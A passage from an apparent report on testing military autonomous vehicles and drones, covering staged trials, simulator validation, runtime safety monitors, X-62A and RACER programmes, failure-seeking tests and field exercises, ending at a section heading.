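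Scale can distort results too. Hobbs and colleagues describe laboratory robots that imitate spacecraft, with one metre of floor representing 1,000 metres of space. A one-centimetre positioning error therefore becomes a 10-metre error in the simulated orbit. This is a demanding test of how the software handles noise, but a poor estimate of how accurately the real spacecraft would fly.

In the first live trials, a safety operator stays close to the robot with a stop control. An Army trial of commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning, Georgia, also proceeds in stages. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that people drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map the routes. According to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*, each vehicle will then carry a safety driver before any switch to driverless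 operation, and the routes avoid the airfield and ammunition supply points.

These trials show how the robot performs in real dust, slopes and glare, but some results are ambiguous because the robot may have been about to stop by itself when the safety operator pressed the button. A careful team scores such a run as a failure under its no-help rule, then replays the moment in simulation to estimate what would have happened. The operator also needs practice, because the robot travels 4 metres during a one-second delay in reacting.

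Removing the operator shows whether the robot can deal with a lost radio link or a blocked track by itself. The range crew should still have a remote stop and keep bystanders away. These trials can't show how a tired platoon will use the robot, which has to be tested in exercises with soldiers.

Before each move, the team should have evidence that the next stage is worth its risk. For the resupply robot, it might require the following:

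| Stage | Evidence to have before moving on |
|---|---|
| Software simulation | The team can explain every collision in the scenarios from the hazard analysis and has fixed or restricted the software accordingly |
| Real hardware, simulated inputs | The robot's computer keeps up at its heaviest workload, and the robot stops when the team disconnects any sensor or radio link |
| Surrogate vehicle | Live results agree with predictions made in advance, and the emergency stop works every time |
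| Live, with a safety operator | The robot has completed the planned number of runs without help, and it can stop with a full load on the steepest slope |
| Live, without one | The robot has met the pass mark in each condition where soldiers will work beside it |

If the robot fails, the team goes back a stage. When a controller works in simulation but fails in reality, Hobbs and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation lacks something, which engineers then add before retraining the controller. A robot can also be at different stages for different tasks. The supply robot might drive unattended on gravel while engineers still test how it handles oncoming trucks in simulation.

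### Letting real vehicles meet simulated ones

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated participants in one trial. The labels come from military training. In the live part, real people use real equipment; in the virtual part, real people operate simulated equipment; and in the constructive part, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment.

For example, the real resupply robot might drive along an empty track while a soldier in a driving simulator steers a virtual truck towards it, followed by ten computer-generated trucks. The network sends the trucks' positions to the robot, which has to pull over to let the convoy pass. If it makes a mistake, there is no physical truck to hit, so the team can repeat the encounter at different speeds without risking a driver or borrowing eleven trucks.

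The result depends on where data about the simulated trucks enters the robot's software. If the network gives their positions directly to the route planner, the trial tests the planner but bypasses the cameras, so the robot might plan well around a truck that its cameras would have missed. The team could feed artificial images to the perception software instead, but then the result depends on how realistic those images are.

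Delayed data also causes position errors. If a truck approaches at 10 metres per second and its position arrives 0.2 seconds late, the robot places it 2 metres from its actual position. Testers therefore need synchronised clocks and a record of the delay on every run. The Department of Defense also notes that two widely used simulation platforms, Unity and Unreal Engine, handle rotation differently. A conversion mistake could make a truck driving along the track appear to be parked across it.

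### Checking a simulator against live runs

A team can check a simulator's accuracy by having it predict the result of a live trial before anyone knows it. This is a better check than how realistic the simulator's pictures look, which is weak evidence of accuracy. The team freezes the software version and writes down the conditions, the predicted measurements and how much error it will accept. It then runs the live trials and compares the measurements with the predictions.

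Take the braking measurements from the designed experiment, in which the robot stopped short of a dummy. Suppose the team had accepted an error of up to 0.3 metres:

| Condition | Predicted distance from dummy | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Day, clear air | 4.1 m | 4.0 m |
| Day, dust | 3.7 m | 3.6 m |
| Night, clear air | 3.4 m | 3.5 m |
| Night, dust | 3.0 m | 1.1 m |

The simulator is good enough for braking in the first three conditions but badly wrong in the fourth, at night. The team should accept it only for particular uses and conditions, because accepting it as a whole would hide the night-time problem.

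Engineers might now add scattered headlight beams to the dust model and adjust it until it gives 1.1 metres. That would turn the night runs in dust into development data, so the engineers would need to predict something new, such as the distance at dusk in thinner dust, and run a trial to check the prediction.

Checking only the final distance can also mislead, because two errors may cancel out. If the simulated camera detects the dummy too late and the simulated brakes grip too well, the final distance could still match the live trial, but the simulation would give the wrong distance on a different surface. The team should also compare when the camera detects the dummy, when the brakes engage and how quickly the robot slows.

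Success rates are harder to check than distances. If a simulator predicts 95 per cent success at night in dust and the robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a robot with a 95 per cent success rate would do that badly only about three times in 1,000. A result that agrees with the prediction is weaker evidence. Success in all 20 trials would fit a true rate of 95 per cent, but it would also fit one of 86 per cent.

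A large number of simulated runs can't make up for a poor model. If the robot succeeds in 9,500 of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 94.6 to 95.4 per cent. That interval describes the robot's success rate in the simulator and doesn't include uncertainty about whether the simulator is accurate. A report should therefore never add simulated successes to live ones.

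### How runtime assurance works

Live trials need protection against software that behaves unexpectedly. Runtime assurance provides some of it, using a monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the autonomy nears a safety limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, meaning that it responds in the same way whenever it gets the same inputs. On the resupply robot, it could work like this:

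1. The monitor measures the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person ahead many times a second.
2. It calculates the shortest distance at which the robot could still stop safely, and treats that distance as the limit.
3. When the robot reaches the limit, the monitor disconnects the driving software from the steering, motors and brakes.
4. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, brakes in a straight line.
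5. The monitor gives control back only when the way ahead has been clear for three seconds. If it stays blocked, the handler decides what to do.

The limit in the second step is the sum of four distances:

d = c + e + vt + v²/(2a)

Here c is the clearance the robot must keep, e is the largest expected error in measuring distance, v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the robot. With a clearance of 2 metres, an error of 0.5 metres, a speed of 4 metres per second, a delay of 0.25 seconds, and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 7.5 metres from a person standing still.

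On wet grass, the brakes might slow the robot only half as quickly, in which case the limit should be 11.5 metres. If the monitor still uses 7.5 metres, the robot will be moving at about 1.7 metres per second when it reaches the person, even with its brakes fully on. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to find such limits and check them in real time.

The three-second rule for returning control also needs testing. Without it, the monitor would return control to the driving software while the person was still in front of the robot, because the limit shrinks as the robot slows. The software might then start forward again, and the robot would approach the person in a series of short lurches.

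Runtime assurance doesn't require testers to know how the supervised software works, so they can try learned software that nobody can fully explain. It protects only against dangers that the monitor can measure and the fallback can avoid. If the monitor and the driving software share a camera that misses a crouching soldier, neither will trigger the brakes. The monitor also won't intervene if the robot drives safely to the wrong platoon. Stopping may itself be dangerous if the robot is under fire, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying or hand control to a pilot.

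The team therefore has to test the monitor as a separate safety system by giving it false distances, freezing the driving software and triggering the fallback on the steepest slope. It should also count how often the monitor intervenes, because a robot could make 100 deliveries without touching anyone even though its driving software needed the monitor to intervene on 12 of them.

### The X-62A: machine-learning agents in a crewed fighter

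The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified to fly under the control of experimental software. It stands in for future uncrewed combat aircraft in live trials, with safety pilots aboard who can take over.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, used the X-62A test aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. Developers first trained machine-learning agents to fly dogfights (close-range air combat) in simulated F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that they loaded the agents into the X-62A less than three years later, in early December 2022, and flew several flights over several days. The flights showed that the agents could control a full-size fighter. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which was testing its own agents on the aircraft, quoted an official who called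 live flights critical for checking how far the simulator differed from reality.

Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A flies, reported 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop. That September, less than a year after the team first installed the agents, the X-62A flew a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot.

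Part of the speed came from the aircraft's design. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that testers could fly software from any developer, revise it and fly it again within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed this to the aircraft's safety trip system, which lets the team try updated software without raising new airworthiness problems.

The software changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights did not test one fixed system and cannot be treated as a reliability test. The dogfights are good evidence that the agents, the safety system and the pilots aboard could operate safely together, though Edwards Air Force Base took them as proof that aircraft can use this kind of AI safely. They do not show whether the agents would be safe without the safety system and pilots, and a different aircraft would need its own trials.

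Later flights, in a campaign named HAVE HEAT, added a real infrared sensor that gave an agent live information about a target. The agent flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts and the definition of success. Even 27 successes in 27 independent attempts with unchanged software would support a claim of only about 89 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence.

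DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At those distances a safety pilot can't see the opponent and may find it harder to tell a clever manoeuvre from a mistake.

### RACER: from short courses to a team of four vehicles

DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme aimed to make driverless vehicles cross rough country as fast as people drive it. The first vehicles were Polaris off-road buggies with added sensors and computers. DARPA (2022) reported that each one collected four terabytes of data an hour, which the research teams could use to develop their driving software.

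In the first RACER experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2022, the teams made more than 40 runs of about two miles each on six courses, at speeds just under 20 miles per hour. DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) identifies recognising obstacles at speed as the main difficulty. The second experiment was held on harder terrain at Camp Roberts, also in California.

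DARPA (2023) reported that in the third trial, the teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to 11 miles and reached about 25 miles per hour. The 12 vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course, an average of 10 miles per hour. The average is more useful than the top speed for planning a supply run because it gives a better estimate of arrival times.

These measured results suggest real progress in a year, but it is unclear how much came from better software, because the length and difficulty of the courses also changed. The programme manager said the teams had also interacted less with the vehicles during runs. A tester would want a figure for this, such as miles driven per intervention, and the reason for each intervention.

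DARPA then put the software on a much larger vehicle, a 12-ton tracked machine that steers by driving its left and right tracks at different speeds. *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (DARPA, 2024) reports that the machine drove itself successfully in Texas. This was a useful check that the software could work on a different vehicle, but braking and turning results from a buggy would not apply to a machine of that weight.

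The programme's later events were mostly demonstrations. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, paired the heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. They had been rehearsing since October 1 for an event at the end of the month, according to Roaten in *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*. A rehearsed success shows that soldiers and equipment can do the task at least once, on prepared ground. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin used the smaller vehicles for reconnaissance.

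DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software that can drive without GPS and that engineers can retrain for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. These claims need separate tests. The retraining time doesn't show how well the retrained vehicle drives. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes soldiers at Fort Hood directing autonomous vehicles by assigning them a GPS location. A vehicle might still reach that location without using satellite signals on the way, but testers would need to report whether anyone had jammed those signals.

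On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles worked as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026) reported in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could look for enemy forces ahead of its troops. An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and sent the vehicles to search. One climbed a hill while three waited, and it stopped halfway when it detected a possible target. Two of the others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket then struck a target about 300 yards away.

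At Fort Knox, four autonomous DARPA vehicles drove with no one at the wheel and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any attack. According to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relayed the Army's account, the operator saw a cropped image of each detection. The rocket strike was simulated. This was the first test of the whole sequence from satellite image to vehicles on the ground. The team had previously tested only parts of it at company sites.

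DARPA's deputy programme manager told Campbell and Slayton that the Fort Knox trial was meant to discover the vehicles' potential value and the technical challenges. It was therefore an experiment, and it showed that the parts could work together. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports DARPA's claim that the testers consider the vehicles ready for other missions, including carrying food and ammunition. One successful sequence, with no published success rates, isn't enough to support that claim. Supporting it would take repeated deliveries, with a count of late arrivals and human interventions.

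DARPA plans another trial, with serving soldiers, for December 2026. To produce a measured result, the testers would have to hide a known number of targets, include some harmless vehicles, and record what the robots found, missed and wrongly reported. They would also need to log which images the operator rejected.

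## Testing the robot until it fails

The resupply robot completed all 30 of its deliveries by day in clear air. That record supports using it in those conditions, but it doesn't show how much worse they could get before the robot failed. A robot that fails in drizzle would have the same record as one that fails only in a blizzard. To find the robot's operating limits, testers have to make the task harder until it fails, preferably on a range with a dummy in place of a soldier.

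### Finding the edge of one condition

Boundary testing changes one condition step by step until performance becomes unacceptable. At night, the robot stopped 3.5 metres short of the dummy in clear air but only 1.1 metres short in dust, which breaks the rule that it must stay 2 metres from any person. If visibility was 200 metres on the clear run and 40 metres on the dusty one, the edge lies somewhere between them. Testers can find it by repeatedly trying the midpoint:

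| Run | Visibility | Distance short of dummy | Where the edge must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 m | 3.4 m | Between 40 and 120 m |
| 2 | 80 m | 3.1 m | Between 40 and 80 m |
| 3 | 60 m | 1.9 m | Between 60 and 80 m |
| 4 | 70 m | 2.6 m | Between 60 and 70 m |

Braking also gets worse abruptly. The robot loses 0.3 metres of clearance as visibility falls from 120 to 80 metres, then another 1.2 metres as it falls from 80 to 60. The Department of Defense recommends searching for conditions where a system's output changes rapidly, because small changes in conditions matter most there.

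A single run can easily miss an intermittent failure, so the team should repeat runs on both sides of the point where the robot seems to start failing. If the robot fails one time in four at 80 metres, six runs there have an 82 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. That point is often a band in which failures become more common, and it will move if the robot carries a heavier load or drives faster.

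### Recording why the robot acted

When the robot stops too close to the dummy, an observer can't tell whether it failed to detect the dummy, made a bad decision or braked badly. Cognitive instrumentation records what the system perceived and why it chose an action. The resupply robot's log would include the camera images, the objects its software detected, the routes its planner considered, the commands it sent and the response of the brakes, all timed by one clock.

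| What the log shows | Likely source of the failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image contains the dummy, but the list of detected objects does not | Perception | Run the recorded images through the software again, with and without the dust |
| The software detected the dummy 9 metres ahead, but the planner kept driving | Decision | Give the planner the dummy's exact position in simulation |
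| The planner ordered the brakes on at 8 metres, but the wheels slowed late | Control | Send the same brake command with the autonomy switched off |

These checks isolate one part of the robot at a time. If the planner still steers the robot at the dummy when the simulator gives it the dummy's exact position, better cameras won't solve the problem. The Department of Defense expects such records to help testers distinguish coding errors, poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty hardware, each of which needs a different repair.

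Some decisions are easier to explain from the log than others. A planner that follows written rules can record that it rejected a route because of an obstacle 3 metres away. A neural network might record only that its confidence score for the dummy was 12 per cent, below the required 50. To find out why the score was low, testers have to change the image, perhaps by sharpening the dummy's outline or changing its uniform, and see how the score changes. The Department acknowledges that instrumentation may not make AI components understandable, and that it is expensive and can produce more data than analysts can handle. One compromise is to keep full camera images only for the half-minute around each failure or near miss. Logging also uses computing power, so the team should repeat some runs with the settings that soldiers will use.

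### Letting a computer search for bad outcomes

Boundary testing by hand becomes impractical when many conditions interact. In simulation, a program can vary them all at once, including a person's speed and posture, the moment they step onto the track, the light and the dust. It starts with random scenarios and scores how bad each outcome was, for instance by the smallest gap between the robot and the person. It then tries variations on the worst scenarios. A score works better than a pass or fail because gaps of 20 centimetres and 4 metres would both pass, but the smaller gap suggests that a similar scenario may end in a collision.

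Random variation is also useful by itself. The Department of Defense describes automatic domain randomization, which varies the surroundings and the machine's characteristics, such as sensor noise. But if one scenario in 10,000 leads to a collision, 10,000 random runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A guided search may find the collision sooner. It can keep returning to the same type of failure, however, so testers should restart it from different starting points.

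The team then has to sort the collisions by cause. At 4 metres per second the robot needs 5 metres to stop, so a search will soon produce collisions with people who step out 3 metres ahead. No planner could avoid these at that speed, though they are a reason for the robot to slow down near people. Other collisions may come from mistakes in the simulator, such as a person who walks through a wall. Of the rest, 300 might come from only four faults.

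For each run, the program should save the software version, every setting and the random seed, a number that lets the simulator repeat the run's random events. Testers can then rerun a collision exactly and trace it through the log. They should also stage one or two examples of each fault on the range with a dummy. If the failure doesn't occur there, the simulator may be wrong, or the fault may occur only some of the time.

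### Invalid inputs and lost signals

In failure path testing, testers deliberately create a sequence of events that could lead to an error. One type is fuzz testing, in which a program sends the software large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs. For the resupply robot, the program might take a valid route from the handler's tablet and make the speed negative, delete a field or move the drop point 4,000 kilometres away. The robot should reject the route, show the handler the reason and remain in a safe state. Testers can begin with the robot's wheels off the ground so that it cannot drive away.

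The log should contain the exact message and its timing, so that testers can send it again. Timing matters because even valid commands can cause trouble when they arrive together, such as an order to stop and a new route. If the robot keeps moving, the log should show whether the stop order failed to reach the planner, the planner failed to act on it, or the brakes failed to respond.

Plausible errors are harder to detect than impossible ones. If a handler enters a load of 50 kilograms when the robot is carrying 150, the software may accept the figure because it is within the normal range. Testers can enter increasingly inaccurate loads and measure how much worse the robot brakes.

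Differential testing is useful when nobody has written down the correct response to an input. Testers give the same input to two programs and compare the outputs. The Department of Defense lists this technique, along with fuzz testing, among its methods for operational tests. A disagreement is worth investigating, but agreement is weaker evidence because both programs may contain the same mistake.

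Testers should also cut off each sensor and radio link at different points in the mission, sometimes for a second and sometimes permanently. They record how long the robot takes to detect the loss, what it does next, how far it travels and what the handler's tablet displays. A robot moving at 4 metres per second travels 12 metres if it takes three seconds to detect a lost camera. A frozen picture may be more dangerous than a blank one because the software can treat it as a live view of a clear track. If the log lists the frozen camera as working, the problem is in perception. If the software registered the loss but the robot kept driving, the team should check the planner.

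Restoring the radio link can also cause a failure. A handler might order the robot forward just as the radio drops out, and the order might arrive 30 seconds later, when soldiers are standing in front of the robot. Testers can reproduce this in simulation by delaying the recorded order by the same amount.

Unplugging a satellite-navigation receiver does not adequately simulate jamming or deceiving it, because a receiver under attack may keep supplying wrong positions. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) reports that early versions of Anduril's Ghost drone struggled against Russian electronic warfare in Ukraine. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the start of the war, and that the Ghost X, which reached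 the front in December 2023, showed that the company had dealt with them.

### People who try to fool the machine

Human adversaries can try things that nobody programmed into a simulator. Testers might ask them to touch the robot undetected or lure it off the track, and give them time to learn from each attempt. The team should film every attempt and record the adversary's clothing, posture and distance from the robot. When a trick works, the same person should repeat it and then walk upright along the same route in the same light. If the robot fails to detect the person both times, the trick probably wasn't the cause.

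Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes such a contest in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). According to Business Insider's account, a DARPA team spent six days training a robot to detect people, with help from Marines. The Marines then devised a game to test it. Eight of them placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two others hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another carried branches from a fir tree. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* links the robot to Squad X, which DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes as an attempt to make AI a partner to infantry squads.

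The robot had most likely learned from examples of people moving normally on foot, and a somersaulting Marine was too different from them. More footage of the same Marines walking might not have helped. But the box and the branches also hid parts of the body, so even a detector with much better training data could have missed the Marines. A human sentry would probably have stopped a moving cardboard box without seeing who was inside, because a sentry's job is to notice anything suspicious. The designers may have made both the robot's task and its set of examples too narrow.

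The story shows that these disguises could work, but not how often. Even if all eight Marines reached the robot and their attempts were independent, the result would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such attempts succeed at least 69 per cent of the time. The attempts weren't all independent, because two Marines shared a box. A proper test would also need to measure how often the robot detects people walking normally. The anecdote is poor evidence about person-detecting robots in general, but it is a good reason to include strange movements in a test, and handlers can learn a lot by trying to trick their own robot.

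### Unplanned failures in 2025 and 2026

Several American trials in 2025 exposed unplanned failures. In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that this happened to more than a dozen boats. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned that people could die if nobody corrected the software configuration immediately.

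The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes the company's reply that large integration exercises are the right place for such problems to surface. Anduril gave the example of several boats that crews had to tow ashore because of a software fault, which the company fixed before testing resumed. Idling may be a sensible response for one boat that receives bad instructions, but a dozen idle boats are a hazard to other vessels, so a test of how one boat responds to lost input could miss the danger.

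Two more accidents followed that summer. Reuters reported that a BlackSea Technologies boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. In a July test off California, a drone boat stalled, and a second one hit it while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and rising out of the water on a wave just before impact. The stall and the second boat's failure to avoid the first were separate failures, and testers could check for the latter alone by placing an empty hull in a boat's path.

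A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic, which made the other boat in the collision, declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the autonomy suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety, and the pause alone doesn't show that its software was at fault.

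In November, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One nosedived 8,000 feet, according to a test summary obtained by Reuters. The Air Force's special operations command confirmed that the demonstration took place but declined to comment further. Another Anduril drone, a Ghost X, had earlier spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany during an exercise that began in January. Anduril blamed that crash on a rotor problem it said it had fixed, and called the reported incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests. The Army's 10th Mountain Division said that crashes can happen when units experiment, and that the Ghost X had performed strongly but needed better power management in extreme cold.

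*Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation by Jeans, describes a failed test in July 2025 that endangered people in another aircraft. The company Shield AI was testing whether its V-BAT drone could detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew nearby in a Cessna, with one employee's young son aboard, and had to steer away when the drone failed to detect them. Shield AI defended its safety record and said operational mishaps were common for this kind of drone. Testing first with a simulated Cessna would have been safer, although it wouldn't have tested the drone's sensors in the same way.

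The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that safety rules for tests should reflect the different risk to human life when a machine has no crew. That could let testers push the machine closer to failure. But the people at risk in these accidents were in a towing boat, on the ground and in another aircraft, so looser rules still have to protect everyone near the machine.

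The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter from General Atomics, crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company president said the autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed on 21 May after safety reviews and software changes.

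An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the service's decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. Accepting that risk is reasonable when a crash injures nobody and engineers find the cause, though finding such a fault in simulation is cheaper. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the aircraft had fired a missile at a simulated target by 1 December. Releasing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and balance in flight, so the shot was a useful test of the repaired autopilot, although it was only one test.

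### Whether testers find only what they think of

Staged attacks are limited to what the people staging them can imagine. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. Automated search has the same limit. If every simulated person walks upright, the search will never test the robot against someone doing somersaults, no matter how many times it runs.

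Testers can provoke a failure without predicting its exact cause. For example, they can cut the connection between a boat and its autonomy software to see what happens, without knowing which software bug would break it. Simulating general types of problems, such as lost signals, late messages and wrong weights, can expose faults that no one had in mind. Adversaries who haven't worked on the machine can find other faults, especially if testers give them a goal without telling them how to reach it.

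Two independent teams can also give a rough idea of how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with six in common, for a total of 16. The second team found half of the first team's failure modes, which suggests that it found about half of all that exist. That would make about 20 in total, with four still unknown. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure mode was equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so 20 is probably too low. The objection is therefore partly right, because testers can't show that no surprises remain, although more varied attacks reduce their number.

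### Finding a failure and estimating how often it will happen

A program that searches for collisions spends most of its time in conditions that cause them, so 300 collisions in 5,000 simulated runs doesn't mean the robot will have a 6 per cent collision rate in service. To estimate a rate for the performance map, testers need new runs chosen without regard to the outcome, and an estimate of how often the platoon will meet those conditions.

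The search might show that the resupply robot has trouble detecting crouching soldiers at night in dust. The team then stages 20 live runs with a crouching dummy, and the robot fails to stop in six of them, a failure rate of 30 per cent with an exact 95 per cent interval of 12 to 54 per cent. If the platoon expects one such encounter in every 500 deliveries, the failure should happen about six times in 10,000 deliveries. If it expects one in every 100, the failure should happen about 30 times. A total for all known failures would still omit those nobody has found.

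Public accident reports rarely contain enough information for this calculation. Anduril said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters couldn't determine how many test flights had failed. Jeans reported that Shield AI had lost more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in its own fleet to crashes during testing or training over 18 months. Calculating a crash rate per flight would also require the number of flights. Shield AI said its customers had reported only 10 operational mishaps since early 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because test crews may fly more often or attempt more dangerous manoeuvres.

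An enemy can also make a rare failure common. Crouching soldiers may block the robot by chance once in 500 deliveries, but an enemy who discovers the weakness could put a dummy on the track every night. For failures that an enemy can cause, testers should estimate how easily the enemy could discover and repeat them, because they may happen far more often in combat than in ordinary use.

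## Exercises with soldiers and an opposing force

A field exercise shows whether an enemy could exploit the resupply robot's weaknesses in practice. Soldiers use the robot on a mission while an opposing force, troops playing the enemy, tries to defeat them. In the freest part of the exercise, neither side follows the test team's list of runs, so problems nobody planned for turn up. The lack of set runs also makes an exercise a poor way to measure how often each problem occurs.

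### How an exercise runs

The unit first learns to use the equipment. In September 2023, the US Army picked an infantry company at Fort Benning, Georgia, then called Fort Moore, to form an experimental robotics platoon. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes how it trained. Soldiers began by handling the robots with help from Army trainers and the manufacturers' staff. They could operate all the equipment within a week and troubleshoot it after about two. Leaders then practised timing the robots' movements in exercises without troops, and finally the platoon fought an opposing force that was free to act as it liked.

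A team that skips the initial training stage can't tell whether a poor result came from the robot or from a handler's mistake. Testers should leave results from the training days off the performance map, though the mistakes people make that week are worth recording.

Situational drills repeat one kind of encounter. In a drill for the resupply robot, the opposing force might jam the radio link 500 metres from the drop point, three times by day and three times by night, while observers record what the robot and the handler do. In free play, the opposing force gets an aim, such as keeping the platoon short of water for two days, and chooses its own methods. It might block the track, follow the robot to find the platoon, or ignore the robot and ambush the soldiers who come to unload it.

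Free play can leave gaps in the evidence. If the opposing force never attacks the robot, for example, the exercise doesn't show how well the robot resists attack, and the team should ask for more drills before the participants leave.

Besides the robot's log, testers need records of the whole unit, including the positions of soldiers and vehicles, radio traffic and notes from observers on both sides. Engagement-simulation equipment, which lets troops fire at each other without live ammunition, can supply part of this record. British and Kenyan soldiers used it to review a joint exercise, according to UKPOL's *British Army and KDF Test Cutting-Edge Military Tech in Joint Training* (2024). The team should also log how many minutes soldiers spend towing, charging and repairing the robot, and every time a company engineer touches it. Otherwise the test will overstate the work saved by a robot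 that keeps two soldiers busy.

Soon after each mission, the participants hold an after-action review to work out what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to do differently next time. The opposing force should attend, because only its members can explain their choices. Suppose the platoon reports that the robot stopped for no reason 400 metres short of the drop point, and the log shows that it lost its radio link there. A sergeant from the opposing force then explains that he put a jammer beside the track after watching the robot take the same route the night before. The robot's response to a lost link may need work, but the sergeant's explanation shows that the platoon could also vary its route.

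Testers should collect written answers from each soldier before the group discusses the mission. A private may not want to contradict the company commander, and soldiers' memories tend to converge once they have heard each other's accounts. Testers should then assign someone to address each finding and check the fix in a later mission.

*AEWE 2022 hones Army modernization advances at Soldier and small unit level* (U.S. Army, 2022) describes an "Insights Day" that closed a four-month experiment at Fort Benning. Army leaders, allies, industry, researchers and the defence press attended. A public briefing like this spreads lessons widely, but it can't replace a discussion within the platoon on the evening of an exercise, when a soldier is more likely to admit an embarrassing mistake.

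### What soldiers and an enemy add to range tests

Operators are usually well rested when they test a system on a range. Colonel Ryan Bell, who took a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division and more than 500 drones to an exercise in April 2026, wants drones that a 19-year-old can fly after 48 hours awake, he said in a press briefing transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). Testers can measure the effect of fatigue by running the same drill on the first morning and the third night of an exercise.

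Exercises also continue in weather that would close a range, and on ground without a garage or power outlet. A resupply robot that charges overnight in a shed may have nowhere to charge when the platoon moves every few hours. Bell's brigade fitted power inverters to its squad vehicles so that each squad could recharge its own batteries. Cold also drains batteries. The Army plans to test supply robots in winter conditions at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*). That trial could begin to supply the snow data missing from a performance map.

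Young and Winstead warn that a unit's own radios, drones and robots can jam one another unless the unit manages its frequencies closely. Testers cannot find this fault by running one robot by itself. Transmissions also give away positions. Bell's soldiers used the robots' signals to find where the opposing force was dropping them off. His battalions stayed off the radio for hours at a time, and one moved 17 kilometres undetected. A robot that needs a constant link to its handler would be hard to take on a march like that.

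The experimental platoon also struggled with tempo, the pace at which a unit moves and fights. It sent armed robots ahead to draw the enemy's first shots, but the soldiers behind them often opened fire before the robots had made contact.

Soldiers also improvise. When Bell's brigade noticed that its soldiers were still going forward to clear obstacles with a grappling hook, the division's workshop took three weeks to build a drone attachment that could drop the hook instead. Improvisation like this is one of the main benefits of an exercise, but it can hide faults. If soldiers learn to wedge a rock under the resupply robot's wheel while they unload it on a slope, the delivery succeeds and nobody reports the weak brake. Observers should therefore write down every workaround.

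### The Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments

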